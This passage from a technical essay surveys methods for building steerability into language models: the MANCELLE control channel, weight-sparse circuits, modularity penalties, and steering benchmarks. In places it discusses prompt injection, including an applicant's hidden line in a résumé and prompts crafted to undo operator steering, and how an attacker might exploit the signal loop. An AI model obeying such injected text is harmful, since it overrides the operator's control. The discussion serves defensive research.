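In the two-source example, suppose the context leaves Wikipedia and Reddit equally likely. Without the source, the model does best by giving "dwelling" and "place" 50% each, for an average loss of 0.69. With the source, it can give the more likely word 90%, and the average loss falls to 0.33. Ignoring the source raises the average loss by 0.37 per prediction. If the context makes Wikipedia 99% likely, the two losses are 0.34 and 0.33, and ignoring the source raises the loss by less than 0.02.

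The general form is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

Here Y is the coming segment, C is the context and F is the signal. The two H terms are the lowest average losses a model can reach without and with the signal. Their difference, the conditional mutual information I, is how much information the signal adds about the segment beyond the context. If this difference is zero, a decoder that ignores the signal predicts just as well as one that uses it, so training does not favor the dependence on the signal that an operator would later use for steering.

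In an ordinary document, much of what comes next is predictable from the earlier text. To make the signals more informative, Castillo and colleagues cut the training documents at 15% of segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations, a step they call splicing. An article on rental deposits might then continue with a passage on volcanoes. The earlier text is misleading there, and the signal is the only advance information about the new subject. At these cuts, the units marked absent are the ones that the original continuation would have activated most strongly compared with the new one, so the signal favors volcanoes over deposits.

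Splicing also creates conflicts between context and label, which accurately labeled documents lack. In a smaller version of the model, with 400 million parameters, splicing made full-strength steering 12.2% stronger without reducing fluency. The gain is modest, probably because the signals were already informative at ordinary boundaries.

There is good evidence that the decoder learned to read the channel. When the team gave an earlier version of the 3B model signals computed from the correct answers, it scored 92% on MMLU because the signals leaked the answers. But the proof concerns training data, where the signal always describes the coming text accurately. When an operator steers the model, the signal doesn't match the text the model would otherwise write, and only experiments can show whether the model follows it. In Castillo and colleagues' tests it usually did, even against prompts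 designed to undo the steering.

### When nobody steers

When the model is in use, the next segment doesn't exist yet, so the software can't extract a signal from it. MANCELLE therefore learns to predict its own next signal. A second output layer estimates which units will be active in the following segment, and the training objective includes a term for its errors:

L = L_LM + 0.1 × L_feat

After each segment, the software marks the units with the highest predictions as present and those with the lowest as absent, and sends this signal to the encoder. This trains the model to infer the label from the text. Higuchi and colleagues found that label-trained models do this poorly when the prompt is short.

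A predicted signal adds no information to what is already in the context, so it cannot improve the model's predictions. Castillo and colleagues accept this because the channel's purpose is control. The text can also influence the channel indirectly, because a user's words affect the predicted units, which become the next signal. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, but expect that doing so would require access to the model's internals. An operator steers the model by blending a target signal with the predicted one. At full strength, the target replaces the prediction entirely, which removes the text's indirect influence.

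Pretraining teaches MANCELLE to follow signals in web documents, so fine-tuning has to extend this to conversation. The fine-tuning data includes about 361,000 replies that GPT-4.1-mini wrote around concepts unrelated to the question. Each reply had to work in its concept from the first sentence without naming it or changing a correct answer. A check removed the roughly 12% of replies that contradicted an unsteered answer to the same question. In one of the paper's samples, the finished model receives a signal for loans and mortgages while explaining the price of Kobe beef, and it compares the beef to a blue-chip stock with a favorable credit risk.

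The control channel does nothing to stop the applicant's hidden line, because an instruction to rate a résumé would still reach the model as ordinary text, as the question about beef did. ASIDE can mark any instruction a developer writes, but the channel's 844 units can convey only subjects, styles and other recurring features of text. The company could use the channel to steer replies away from tenancy law if some combination of units describes the subject well enough. It would still have to put its other instructions in the prompt, where a customer can contradict them.

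## The case for sparse weights and penalties on entanglement

Modules, named concepts and control channels all require someone to list the controls before or during training. Weight sparsity, which forces most of a network's weights to be exactly zero, doesn't need such a list. The argument for it is that if each behavior runs through only a few connections, people can find those connections after training, work out what they do and change them, even if nobody anticipated the behavior. A company that discovered after release that its assistant mishandles questions about deposits could, in principle, trace the fault to a few weights.

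This places the method between the two sides of the debate, because the developer prepares the network for intervention during training but chooses the intervention afterward. The method also draws on the superposition hypothesis, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) cite in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The hypothesis is that an ordinary "dense" network approximates a much larger sparse one whose parts are not tangled together. If each neuron can connect to only a few of the numbers in the hidden state, the network is less able to spread one concept over many of those numbers.

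### Limits and prices

A developer can demand sparsity, or separation between parts of a network, in two ways. A constraint sets a limit:

minimize L(w) subject to g(w) ≤ c

Here L is the prediction loss, g measures the unwanted property, such as the number of nonzero weights, and c is the most of it that the developer will accept. A penalty, also known as an auxiliary loss, instead charges a price λ for the property:

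minimize L(w) + λg(w)

Suppose a single connection of weight w joins two parts of a network that should stay nearly separate, and the developer wants w² to be at most 1. The prediction loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. Adding a penalty of λw² moves the minimum to w = 3/(1 + λ). Setting λ = 2 gives w = 1, which exactly meets the limit.

Suppose the training data changes and the connection matters four times as much for prediction. The loss becomes 4(w − 3)², and the same penalty coefficient gives w = 12/(4 + 2) = 2. The value of w² is then 4, well over the limit of 1, because the improvement in prediction outweighs the larger penalty. A constraint would hold w at 1 in both cases, no matter how much worse the predictions became.

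*Position* (2025), which urges researchers to replace fixed penalties with constraints, argues that a fixed penalty solves a substitute for the developer's actual problem. Lagrangian methods address this by adjusting the penalty coefficient during training. In the example, the coefficient would rise from 2 to 8, which brings w back to 1. Projection instead moves the weights back inside the limit after each step. *Constrained domain adaptation for Image segmentation* (2019) notes that a penalty doesn't guarantee the result but uses one anyway, because it is convenient and reduces the computation needed for training. Steerling's independence loss is also a penalty, so it discourages copies of the named concepts without ruling them out.

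A limit on the number of nonzero weights guarantees only that the network is sparse. Software can count those weights exactly, but no known formula ensures that a person can understand them, so researchers have to test that by experiment.

### One weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI use projection to keep weights sparse. They trained small transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code written by two of OpenAI's language models. At each training step, the optimizer updates all the weights, then the software keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the limit is two, only 0.9 and −0.7 remain. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if its absolute value becomes larger than that of one of the weights that were kept.

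Training starts with a dense network, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. A milder limit allows only one in four activations at each point in the network to be nonzero. The researchers deliberately left one component dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is easy to read, and with it the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

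The limit applies to nonzero weights, so the researchers could widen a network without adding more of them. Wider networks with the same number of nonzero weights predicted better and were easier to interpret, probably because more connections were possible during training. Making a network sparser without changing its size improved interpretability but worsened its predictions.

### Closing a string

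A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, one of the numbers inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the hidden state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

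To find a circuit, the software gives every node a switch and searches for the settings that minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each active node. It freezes the nodes that are switched off at their average activation. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At equal pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models. In the reverse test, freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

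The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on attention, in which a head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies values from the tokens that match.

1. **Detect the opening quote.** A neuron in the first MLP activates on an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. **Classify it.** A second neuron in the same MLP is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
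3. **Look back.** At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
4. **Copy the type.** The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and writes it to the hidden state, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

Someone who understands this circuit could make the model close strings incorrectly by reversing the second neuron's signal. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks, so changing one of the 9 should have fewer side effects than changing a whole neuron.

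The researchers used the model's circuit for closing Python lists to predict its mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, which is below the cutoff, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

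The full network did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

This circuit was harder to trace. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt they could have made much progress on it without examples of the task. So researchers usually have to name a behavior before looking for its circuit, though they don't have to name it before training.

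### Circuits that mislead

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the difference was clear on two of three tasks. But the pruned circuits did not always work the way the full network does.

One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The network had no reason to learn this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Apparently, switching off the right combination of nodes can create a mechanism as well as reveal an existing one.

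Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with a pronoun for the first person. Every pruning example had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. That shortcut gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender. The full network was right about 81% of the time on such sentences, but pruning often found circuits that were almost always wrong. Individual nodes also changed roles. One detected questions in the pruned network but not in the full one, so a developer who edited it to control question marks would have been misled.

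Drori set pruned nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that setting them to their averages, as in the original study, may be more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The practical lesson for control is to test any proposed change in the full network, as the OpenAI researchers did with their bracket attacks.

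### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without pruning. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to describe what those places had in common. Each description was a short Python test, such as whether the current token is "import" or "from".

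To check a description, they restored the weight only where the test was true. The share of the damage that this repaired is

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight only on tokens where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.3409, the inverse score is 0.1. The final score is the lower of recovery and 1 minus the inverse score, which is 0.9 here, and the pass mark is 0.75. A description that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically, because one that applied to every token would otherwise achieve perfect recovery.

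The strictest version of the test required a weight to pass reliably on ten samples of text that the describing model had not seen.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points in a less strict version of the test but left the ranking the same.

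The study is relevant to control because setting a weight to zero is an edit. If a weight's description passes the tests, a developer knows where that edit will have an effect. For example, removing the weight for "import" and "from" did essentially all its damage at those two words. But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most nonzero weights failed the tests even in the best model. Some may have failed because the tests mostly cover a token and its immediate neighbors, which cannot capture a weight that responds to meaning.

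### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need far more compute than dense ones to reach the same ability, so Gao and colleagues also tried to transfer what they learned to an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" between the two. At each attention step and each MLP, one map translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and another translates it back.

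The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards mixed runs that reproduce the dense model's original predictions. In a mixed run, one model processes the text up to some layer and the other takes over across a bridge. The researchers trained only on runs with a single crossing, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every layer.

To edit the dense model, they chose an important node in a sparse circuit, such as the one for the type of quotation mark. If x is its activation on the actual text and x* its activation on the same text with the other mark, the edit is

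h ← h + s(x* − x)b

where h is the dense model's hidden state, b is the node's row in the bridge and s is a strength from 0 to 1. This is activation steering with a vector that comes from a sparse circuit instead of averaged examples.

The team tried two edits on a four-layer dense model. The first steeply raised the probability that the model would close a double quotation mark with a single one. The second had a weaker effect, making the model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while". The researchers call these results preliminary. Both edits changed a choice between two tokens, so the results don't establish how a bridge would compare with a difference of means for changing topic or tone, or how it would affect the rest of the text.

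In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the lead researcher, says that having to pretrain a new model is a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits. The team would like to train sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look in them for patterns that also occur in leading models. If that works, sparse training would mainly help people intervene in ordinary models after training.

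### From small circuits to control

A small circuit shows how little of a network is enough for a task, but removing or steering a behavior requires knowing more. To remove a behavior, a developer must know that no other part of the network can take over, which is why the test of freezing only the circuit's nodes matters. To steer, the developer must know how later layers respond when a node takes a value it wouldn't normally have on a given text. The bridge edits test this, but only for two punctuation choices.

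The size of the circuits is also uncertain. When leogao (2025) announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect complex behavior in capable models to involve extremely large circuits, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. Even in their small models, the harder tasks used concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

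Ordinary networks may also be easier to trace than proponents of this approach assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits without retraining the model. This fits Cammarata's claim that ordinary neurons are already legible, although the 16-fold difference in circuit size suggests that sparse training still helps.

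### Paying a network to form clusters

Weight sparsity limits the number of connections but not where they run. Other work tries to divide a network into clusters that barely interact, without assigning each cluster a function. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) added a training term for this purpose and found that small networks became easier to divide with little loss of accuracy. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark took inspiration from the brain, giving each neuron a position in space and penalizing long connections. This produced visibly modular networks on many simple tasks.

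Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters help people understand a network. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and compute

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If the weights within clusters are 3 and 2 and those between clusters are both 1, C is 13/15, or about 0.87. Training then minimizes the prediction loss minus λC, which rewards separation between clusters. Ordinary training produces little separation. When the researchers divided an ordinary image network into the two best clusters they could find, C was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

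The reward made circuits smaller. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network's circuits contained about 61% more parameters on average than a clustered network's. The connections between clusters made up only 0.37% of the parameters, so removing them can't explain the difference, and training with the reward must have reorganized the network. But the researchers measured circuit size only on small image networks.

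Golechha and colleagues switched clusters off one at a time, then ran each one alone, and found that they were no more specialized than arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks. One cluster in the image network was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but ordinary networks had similar groups. In a small Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialized, and the clustered model did worse than the ordinary one. A developer could easily switch off one of these clusters but would not know in advance which ability the model would lose. In GRAM, by contrast, the labels on the training data determine what each module learns.

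The formula rewards separation but has no term for specialization. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) rewards specialization more directly, by making modules compete for use and scoring the outcome with measures from information theory. In small, controlled experiments, the modules came to handle different groups of inputs without losing accuracy. The groups still emerged from training rather than being chosen by a developer, and the paper says its evidence isn't enough to claim modular computation throughout a network.

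### Why data alone can't separate concepts

Research on disentanglement gives a mathematical reason not to expect the right concepts to emerge from data alone. This research aims for a representation in which each number tracks one factor, such as the size or color of an object in an image. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can achieve this for arbitrary data without labels or assumptions about both the model and the data.

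Suppose size a and color b vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Define two new numbers:

a′ = (a + b)/√2

b′ = (a − b)/√2

The mixed numbers a′ and b′ also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A generator that receives them can convert them back into a and b and then draw the same images equally often, so the images provide no evidence about which pair is the real one. But a control that changed only a′ would alter both size and color. By the theorem, infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever there are two or more independent factors with a probability density, and in each mixture every new number depends on every old one.

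Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each. The random start and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not reliably pick out the good models without labels.

They also found that a penalty can reduce dependence among the values it targets without reducing correlation among the values people use. The encoders in these models produce an average and a spread for each number, then draw a random value from that range. Most of the methods penalized dependence among the random values, and that dependence fell as the penalty grew. But correlation among the averages, which people who use the models work with, generally increased. The one clear exception was a method that penalized correlation among the averages themselves.

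The theorem allows assumptions that favor one solution over another, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that such assumptions may be enough in practice. Weight sparsity is one such assumption. A neuron that responds to size needs one incoming weight if the network stores a and b, but two if it stores a′ and b′, so a limit on nonzero weights favors the unmixed pair. Whether the sparsest solution matches concepts people want to control still depends on the data.

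### Supervising internal variables

Interchange intervention training, introduced in 2022 by *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, removes the ambiguity by specifying what parts of the network should do. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* motivates the method by explaining that people who analyze a trained network have to guess which parts correspond to which variables, and may miss the real structure if they test the wrong guesses.

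In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), the developer starts with a causal model, such as a short program, and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. Suppose the program adds three numbers by first computing S = a + b and then S + c, and the developer assigns S to ten neurons. One training step could go as follows:

1. **Run the program on two inputs.** For (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9.
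2. **Swap the variable.** Running the program on the first input with S set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12.
3. **Make the same swap in the network.** The software runs the network on the first input but replaces the ten neurons' activations with those from the second.
4. **Correct the network.** If its answer is not 12, the optimizer adjusts the weights.

An ordinary network could add correctly without storing S anywhere, but the extra loss trains this one to store S in the chosen neurons and use it in later layers. Because the loss is a penalty, training can still accept a higher value of it in exchange for a lower loss elsewhere. But it directly targets what an operator would do, which is replace an internal value to get the corresponding change in the output. Steerling's practice phases apply the same principle to a concept's direction instead of a program variable.

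To get this precision, the developer has to know the right variables and how they affect the answer before training. That is easy for addition, but for a task like discussing tenancy law, nobody has a program that specifies them. Since the method can be combined with other objectives, a developer could presumably supervise one variable that matters for control, such as whether a request concerns a restricted subject, and let the rest of the network learn from data.

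## Does built-in structure make models easier to steer?

In the few experiments that compare them, built-in controls have so far beaten steering vectors applied to comparable ordinary models. But an ordinary model trained to follow requests for a concept did better than either, so it is unclear how much of the built-in controls' advantage comes from the structure and how much from training to respond to a control.

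### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a company finds that a model with built-in control writes about tenancy law more readily than another model with a steering vector. The first model may just have had more training. To rule this out, the company needs to compare it with an ordinary model that has the same data, size and training recipe. It should also steer both models toward the same concepts and spend the same effort on each, since the performance of a vector built from two examples is weak evidence of how well vectors built from 144 would work. The score has to measure the quality of the writing as well as the strength of the effect.

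Each method should also run at its own best strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that the share of successfully steered replies rises and then falls as strength increases, and that the useful range differs between methods and models. It also found that steering succeeded much less often for low-level targets, such as emoji use and punctuation style, than for more abstract ones, so testing only easy concepts can make any method look better than it is.

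AxBench meets much of this standard. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) credits it with evaluating different methods the same way, but objects that its concepts come from descriptions of SAE features instead of explicit definitions of behavior. That source of concepts may favor MANCELLE, whose control units also come from SAE features.

### MANCELLE against vectors and prompts

Castillo and colleagues tested MANCELLE-3B on 100 AxBench concepts that they had excluded from every stage of its training. The closest ordinary model was Pythia-2.8B, which is about the same size but was trained on 300 billion tokens to MANCELLE's 500 billion. Pythia has no chat version, so the team fine-tuned it on MANCELLE's conversation data, leaving out the replies written around unrelated concepts.

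To steer MANCELLE toward a concept, the software uses the same 144 examples that AxBench supplies for making a steering vector. It computes the difference between each control unit's average activity in examples with the concept and in those without it. This is also a difference of means, but it covers 844 control units instead of the numbers in a hidden state. A second method needs only a sentence describing the concept. It looks for units with similar descriptions, then applies a correction that the team trained once on other concepts.

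In the table, quality is the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency ratings. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages before it. Each method appears at the strength that maximizes the value in the last column.

| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | Control channel, from examples | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| MANCELLE-3B | Control channel, from a description | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
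| Pythia-2.8B | Difference of means | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompting | 0.45 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LoRA | 0.89 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompting, after practice | 1.61 | 1.35 | 1.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompting | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Prompting | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.39 |

Unsteered replies from these models scored about 0.28 for the concept, because some of them mention it by chance. MANCELLE clearly beat every post-hoc method on the Pythia model that had not practiced. The steering vector could raise Pythia's concept score to 1.11, but the quality score was then only 0.03. With MANCELLE, quality fell only from 1.33 without steering to 1.19 at full strength.

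Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B are poor matches for MANCELLE because each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens and had much more post-training. MANCELLE's concept scores were slightly higher than theirs with prompting, but the differences were within the margin of error, and its quality scores were lower by 0.51 and 0.43. Reaching similar concept scores with less than 5% of the training tokens is impressive for a research model, but a company choosing among these models would get about the same effect and better writing by prompting Qwen.

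Averages over 100 concepts also hide failures on individual concepts. On a subset of 50, Castillo and colleagues counted the concepts for which steering reached a concept score of at least 1 with a fluency of at least 0.5. The count was 37 for MANCELLE, 39 for prompting on Qwen, and 6 for the steering vector on Pythia. In one of MANCELLE's published samples, steering should bring rental services into an answer about clothes drawers, but the reply never mentions renting, even at full strength.

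MANCELLE's concept score also rises unevenly as the strength setting increases. It was only 0.37 at half strength, then rose to 0.57, 1.00 and 1.31 over the last three settings. The channel has a strong effect but is poorly calibrated, so an operator who wants only a slight touch of a subject would have to find the setting by trial and error.

The judge was a different model from the one in AxBench, so Castillo and colleagues checked it against three people who rated 150 replies. Its concept ratings correlated with theirs at 0.62, compared with 0.52 among the three people. It gave lower fluency ratings than they did, and replies it rated 1 for fluency averaged 1.5 from the human raters. MANCELLE's average fluency of 0.97 may therefore understate how well it writes, though the same judge scored every model.

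For the company that wants less tenancy law, steering away from a concept is the more relevant test. Reversing the signal computed from examples worked well, and it removed concepts with less loss of fluency than the post-hoc methods did. But the description-based method handled negation badly. A description of avoiding a concept steered the model toward it, apparently because the sentence still matched the concept's units.

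### An ordinary model that practiced

Pythia got the highest concept score in the comparison after Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it a second time. They used the 361,000 concept-laden replies from MANCELLE's training, now with an instruction in each prompt naming the reply's concept. They also mixed in 137,000 normal replies so that Pythia would still answer normally without such an instruction. The second fine-tuning raised the concept score for the same steering prompts from 0.45 to 1.61, with almost no change in quality, and steering succeeded for 47 of 50 concepts.

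Castillo and colleagues argue that the comparison favors Pythia, because Pythia received the concept in the same written form in training and in the test. MANCELLE was trained with signals extracted from the reply itself, but was tested with signals computed from examples or a description. This mismatch does put MANCELLE at a disadvantage, but it is better seen as a drawback of the design than as a flaw in the test, because operators will always have to set the control before the reply exists.

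In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned another copy of Pythia to read a list of up to four of MANCELLE's control units in its prompt, each with a level from 0 to 10. It scored 1.13 for the concept and 1.34 for quality. MANCELLE scored 1.10 and 1.02 when it received units chosen by the same matching of descriptions, without the trained correction. So when the control isn't under attack, a trained model can read this kind of signal from its prompt about as well as MANCELLE reads it from a separate channel. The case for the channel therefore rests more on the results under attack, where the fine-tuned Pythia lost more of its steering than MANCELLE did.

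### The matched comparison at 400 million parameters

Pythia and MANCELLE still learned from different pretraining text. For a stricter test, Castillo and colleagues trained MANCELLE-400M and two ordinary models with the same recipe and source documents. One ordinary model has 399 million parameters, close to MANCELLE-400M's 412 million. The other has the same decoder as MANCELLE-400M but no encoder or cross-attention, so it has only 286 million.

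MANCELLE-400M had a concept score of 1.51 and a fluency of 0.85. On the control of the same size, LoRA scored 0.93 and prompting 0.76, with slightly better fluency. Difference of means reached 1.43 but reduced fluency to 0.05. The smaller control gave nearly the same results, so matching the total size or the decoder makes little difference.

The gap remains when both approaches take equal effort. Given a one-sentence description, MANCELLE-400M scored 1.45, about twice the score from prompting the control model of the same size. This is the best evidence that conditional pretraining makes a model easier to steer than ordinary pretraining followed by standard post-hoc methods.

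But the comparison does not separate the effect of the channel from the effect of practice. The control models were fine-tuned on the same concept-laden replies as MANCELLE, but only MANCELLE received a signal identifying the concept each time. The controls therefore had no practice at following a request for a concept, and such practice is what raised Pythia's score so much. The strongest baseline for MANCELLE-400M would probably be its own control, fine-tuned with the concept named in the prompt, but the study includes that kind of baseline only at the larger size.

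### Steerling before and after practice

Guide Labs published its first systematic steering result for Steerling-8B in February 2026. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The harmonic mean of the two steered scores was 0.997. Guide Labs compared the steered text only with unsteered text, so the result shows that the concept module can change what the model writes, but not that it does so better than other steering methods.

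Madsen and colleagues later added prompting as a comparison and got a less favorable result. They tested a late pretraining checkpoint on 72 randomly chosen concepts and rated quality by fluency and coherence.

| Steerling-8B | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
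| Short mid-training without practice, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short mid-training with practice, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training with practice, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, prompting beat steering overall because its text scored higher on quality. Much of that gap arose because prompting improved on unsteered text, perhaps by giving a model with no instruction training something definite to write about. Steering lowered quality by only 0.136 points compared with unsteered text. Its more serious failure was that a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never activated.

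The two short mid-training runs used the same 10 billion tokens of math-heavy data, one with practice and one without, so comparing them is a well-controlled test of practice. Practice raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving the writing. It added only 0.036 to the concept score, which rose by 0.136 in the run without practice, so other parts of mid-training apparently did more to raise that score.

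The final model scored 1.148, lower than the short run's 1.189 and slightly below the 1.156 that prompting had achieved before mid-training. The comparison with prompting is loose, because prompting might also have improved with further training. The full run used a different mix of data and placed the practice near the start of 150 billion tokens, so some of what the model learned from practice may have faded. When Madsen and colleagues took the harmonic mean for each sample before averaging, the final model scored only 0.963, because samples that fail on either rating pull this average down more.

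The paper compares steered Steerling with unsteered and prompted Steerling, but not with a matched ordinary model steered by a vector. The researchers trained pairs of small models with and without the concept module, but used them to study prediction loss and interpretability. The results therefore show that practice improves a model with this architecture, but they don't support the paper's statement that steering without prompts "is not possible in other existing models". Other researchers have steered ordinary models without prompts for years.

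Steerling's score of 1.148 and MANCELLE's 1.25 can't be compared, because the two projects measured different things. Guide Labs tested Steerling on concepts from its own library and used a quality score that doesn't account for the instruction, while Castillo and colleagues tested MANCELLE on concepts it had not trained on.

Guide Labs could run a simpler test without a second model. It could build a difference-of-means vector for each concept inside Steerling and compare its steering performance with that of the concept's stored embedding. If the two steered equally well, the embedding's role in the model's predictions would give it no advantage for steering.

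### A direction can matter and still steer badly

Steerling's unresponsive concepts count against the inference behind named concepts, that adding more of a direction the model uses should steer it well.

CB-LLM, the concept-bottleneck design with an unnamed side pathway, suggests another reason built-in structure may not make a model easier to steer. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) built one from Llama 3 8B, using the categories of standard datasets, such as sports and business news, as its concepts. To test steering, the researchers set one concept's neuron to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and had a classifier check the category. They warn that the output layer may rely too heavily on the side pathway, leaving the concept neurons with little influence on the text. They report that adversarial training, which removes category information from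 that pathway, can make the model significantly easier to steer. So an architecture that provides a control may also need a training objective that makes the model depend on it.

Interventions on the classifier version had a clear effect but were not perfectly targeted. Removing the concept "overpriced" from a model that rates restaurant and shop reviews changed its rating of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model labeled 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price. The rest changed for another reason, or the second model missed the complaint.

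*TopK Language Models* (2025) builds sparse neurons into the network and steers the model by adding a constant to one neuron. Raising a neuron linked to work produced noticeably more text about work. The researchers chose neurons that already seemed to respond to a single concept and showed examples of the output. These examples show that steering can have an effect, but not that the design steers better than an ordinary one.

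Work on ordinary models suggests that how a model represents a concept affects how well it can be steered toward that concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found, across model families, that difference-of-means vectors steer better toward concepts whose positive and negative examples are better separated in the hidden states. This is compatible with the AxBench result that such vectors detect concepts well but steer poorly, because AxBench compares methods with one another, while the 2026 paper compares concepts under one method.

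*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors made from seven kinds of prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions, but behaviors that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. The study concludes that better examples can't fix this unreliability, because it comes mainly from how the model represents the behavior. If so, the result gives some support to building in control, since training shapes those representations. But the study also suggests that more flexible interventions, applied after training, might work on the difficult behaviors.

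### Switching experts on and off

In a mixture-of-experts model, an operator can change which experts process the hidden state instead of adding a vector to it. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) describes how to do this by changing the router's scores without changing the weights. The software switches an expert on by raising its score just above the highest in the layer, and switches one off by lowering its score just below the lowest.

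Suppose four experts have scores of −0.5, −1.4, −2.3 and −3.0, and the model uses the top two. Normally the first and second experts run. If the operator switches the first off and the fourth on, with a margin of 0.1, their scores become −3.1 and −0.4. The fourth and second experts now run, and the fourth receives about 73% of the weight. It gets the larger share because the method moves it to the top of the ranking, even though the router had given it the lowest score.

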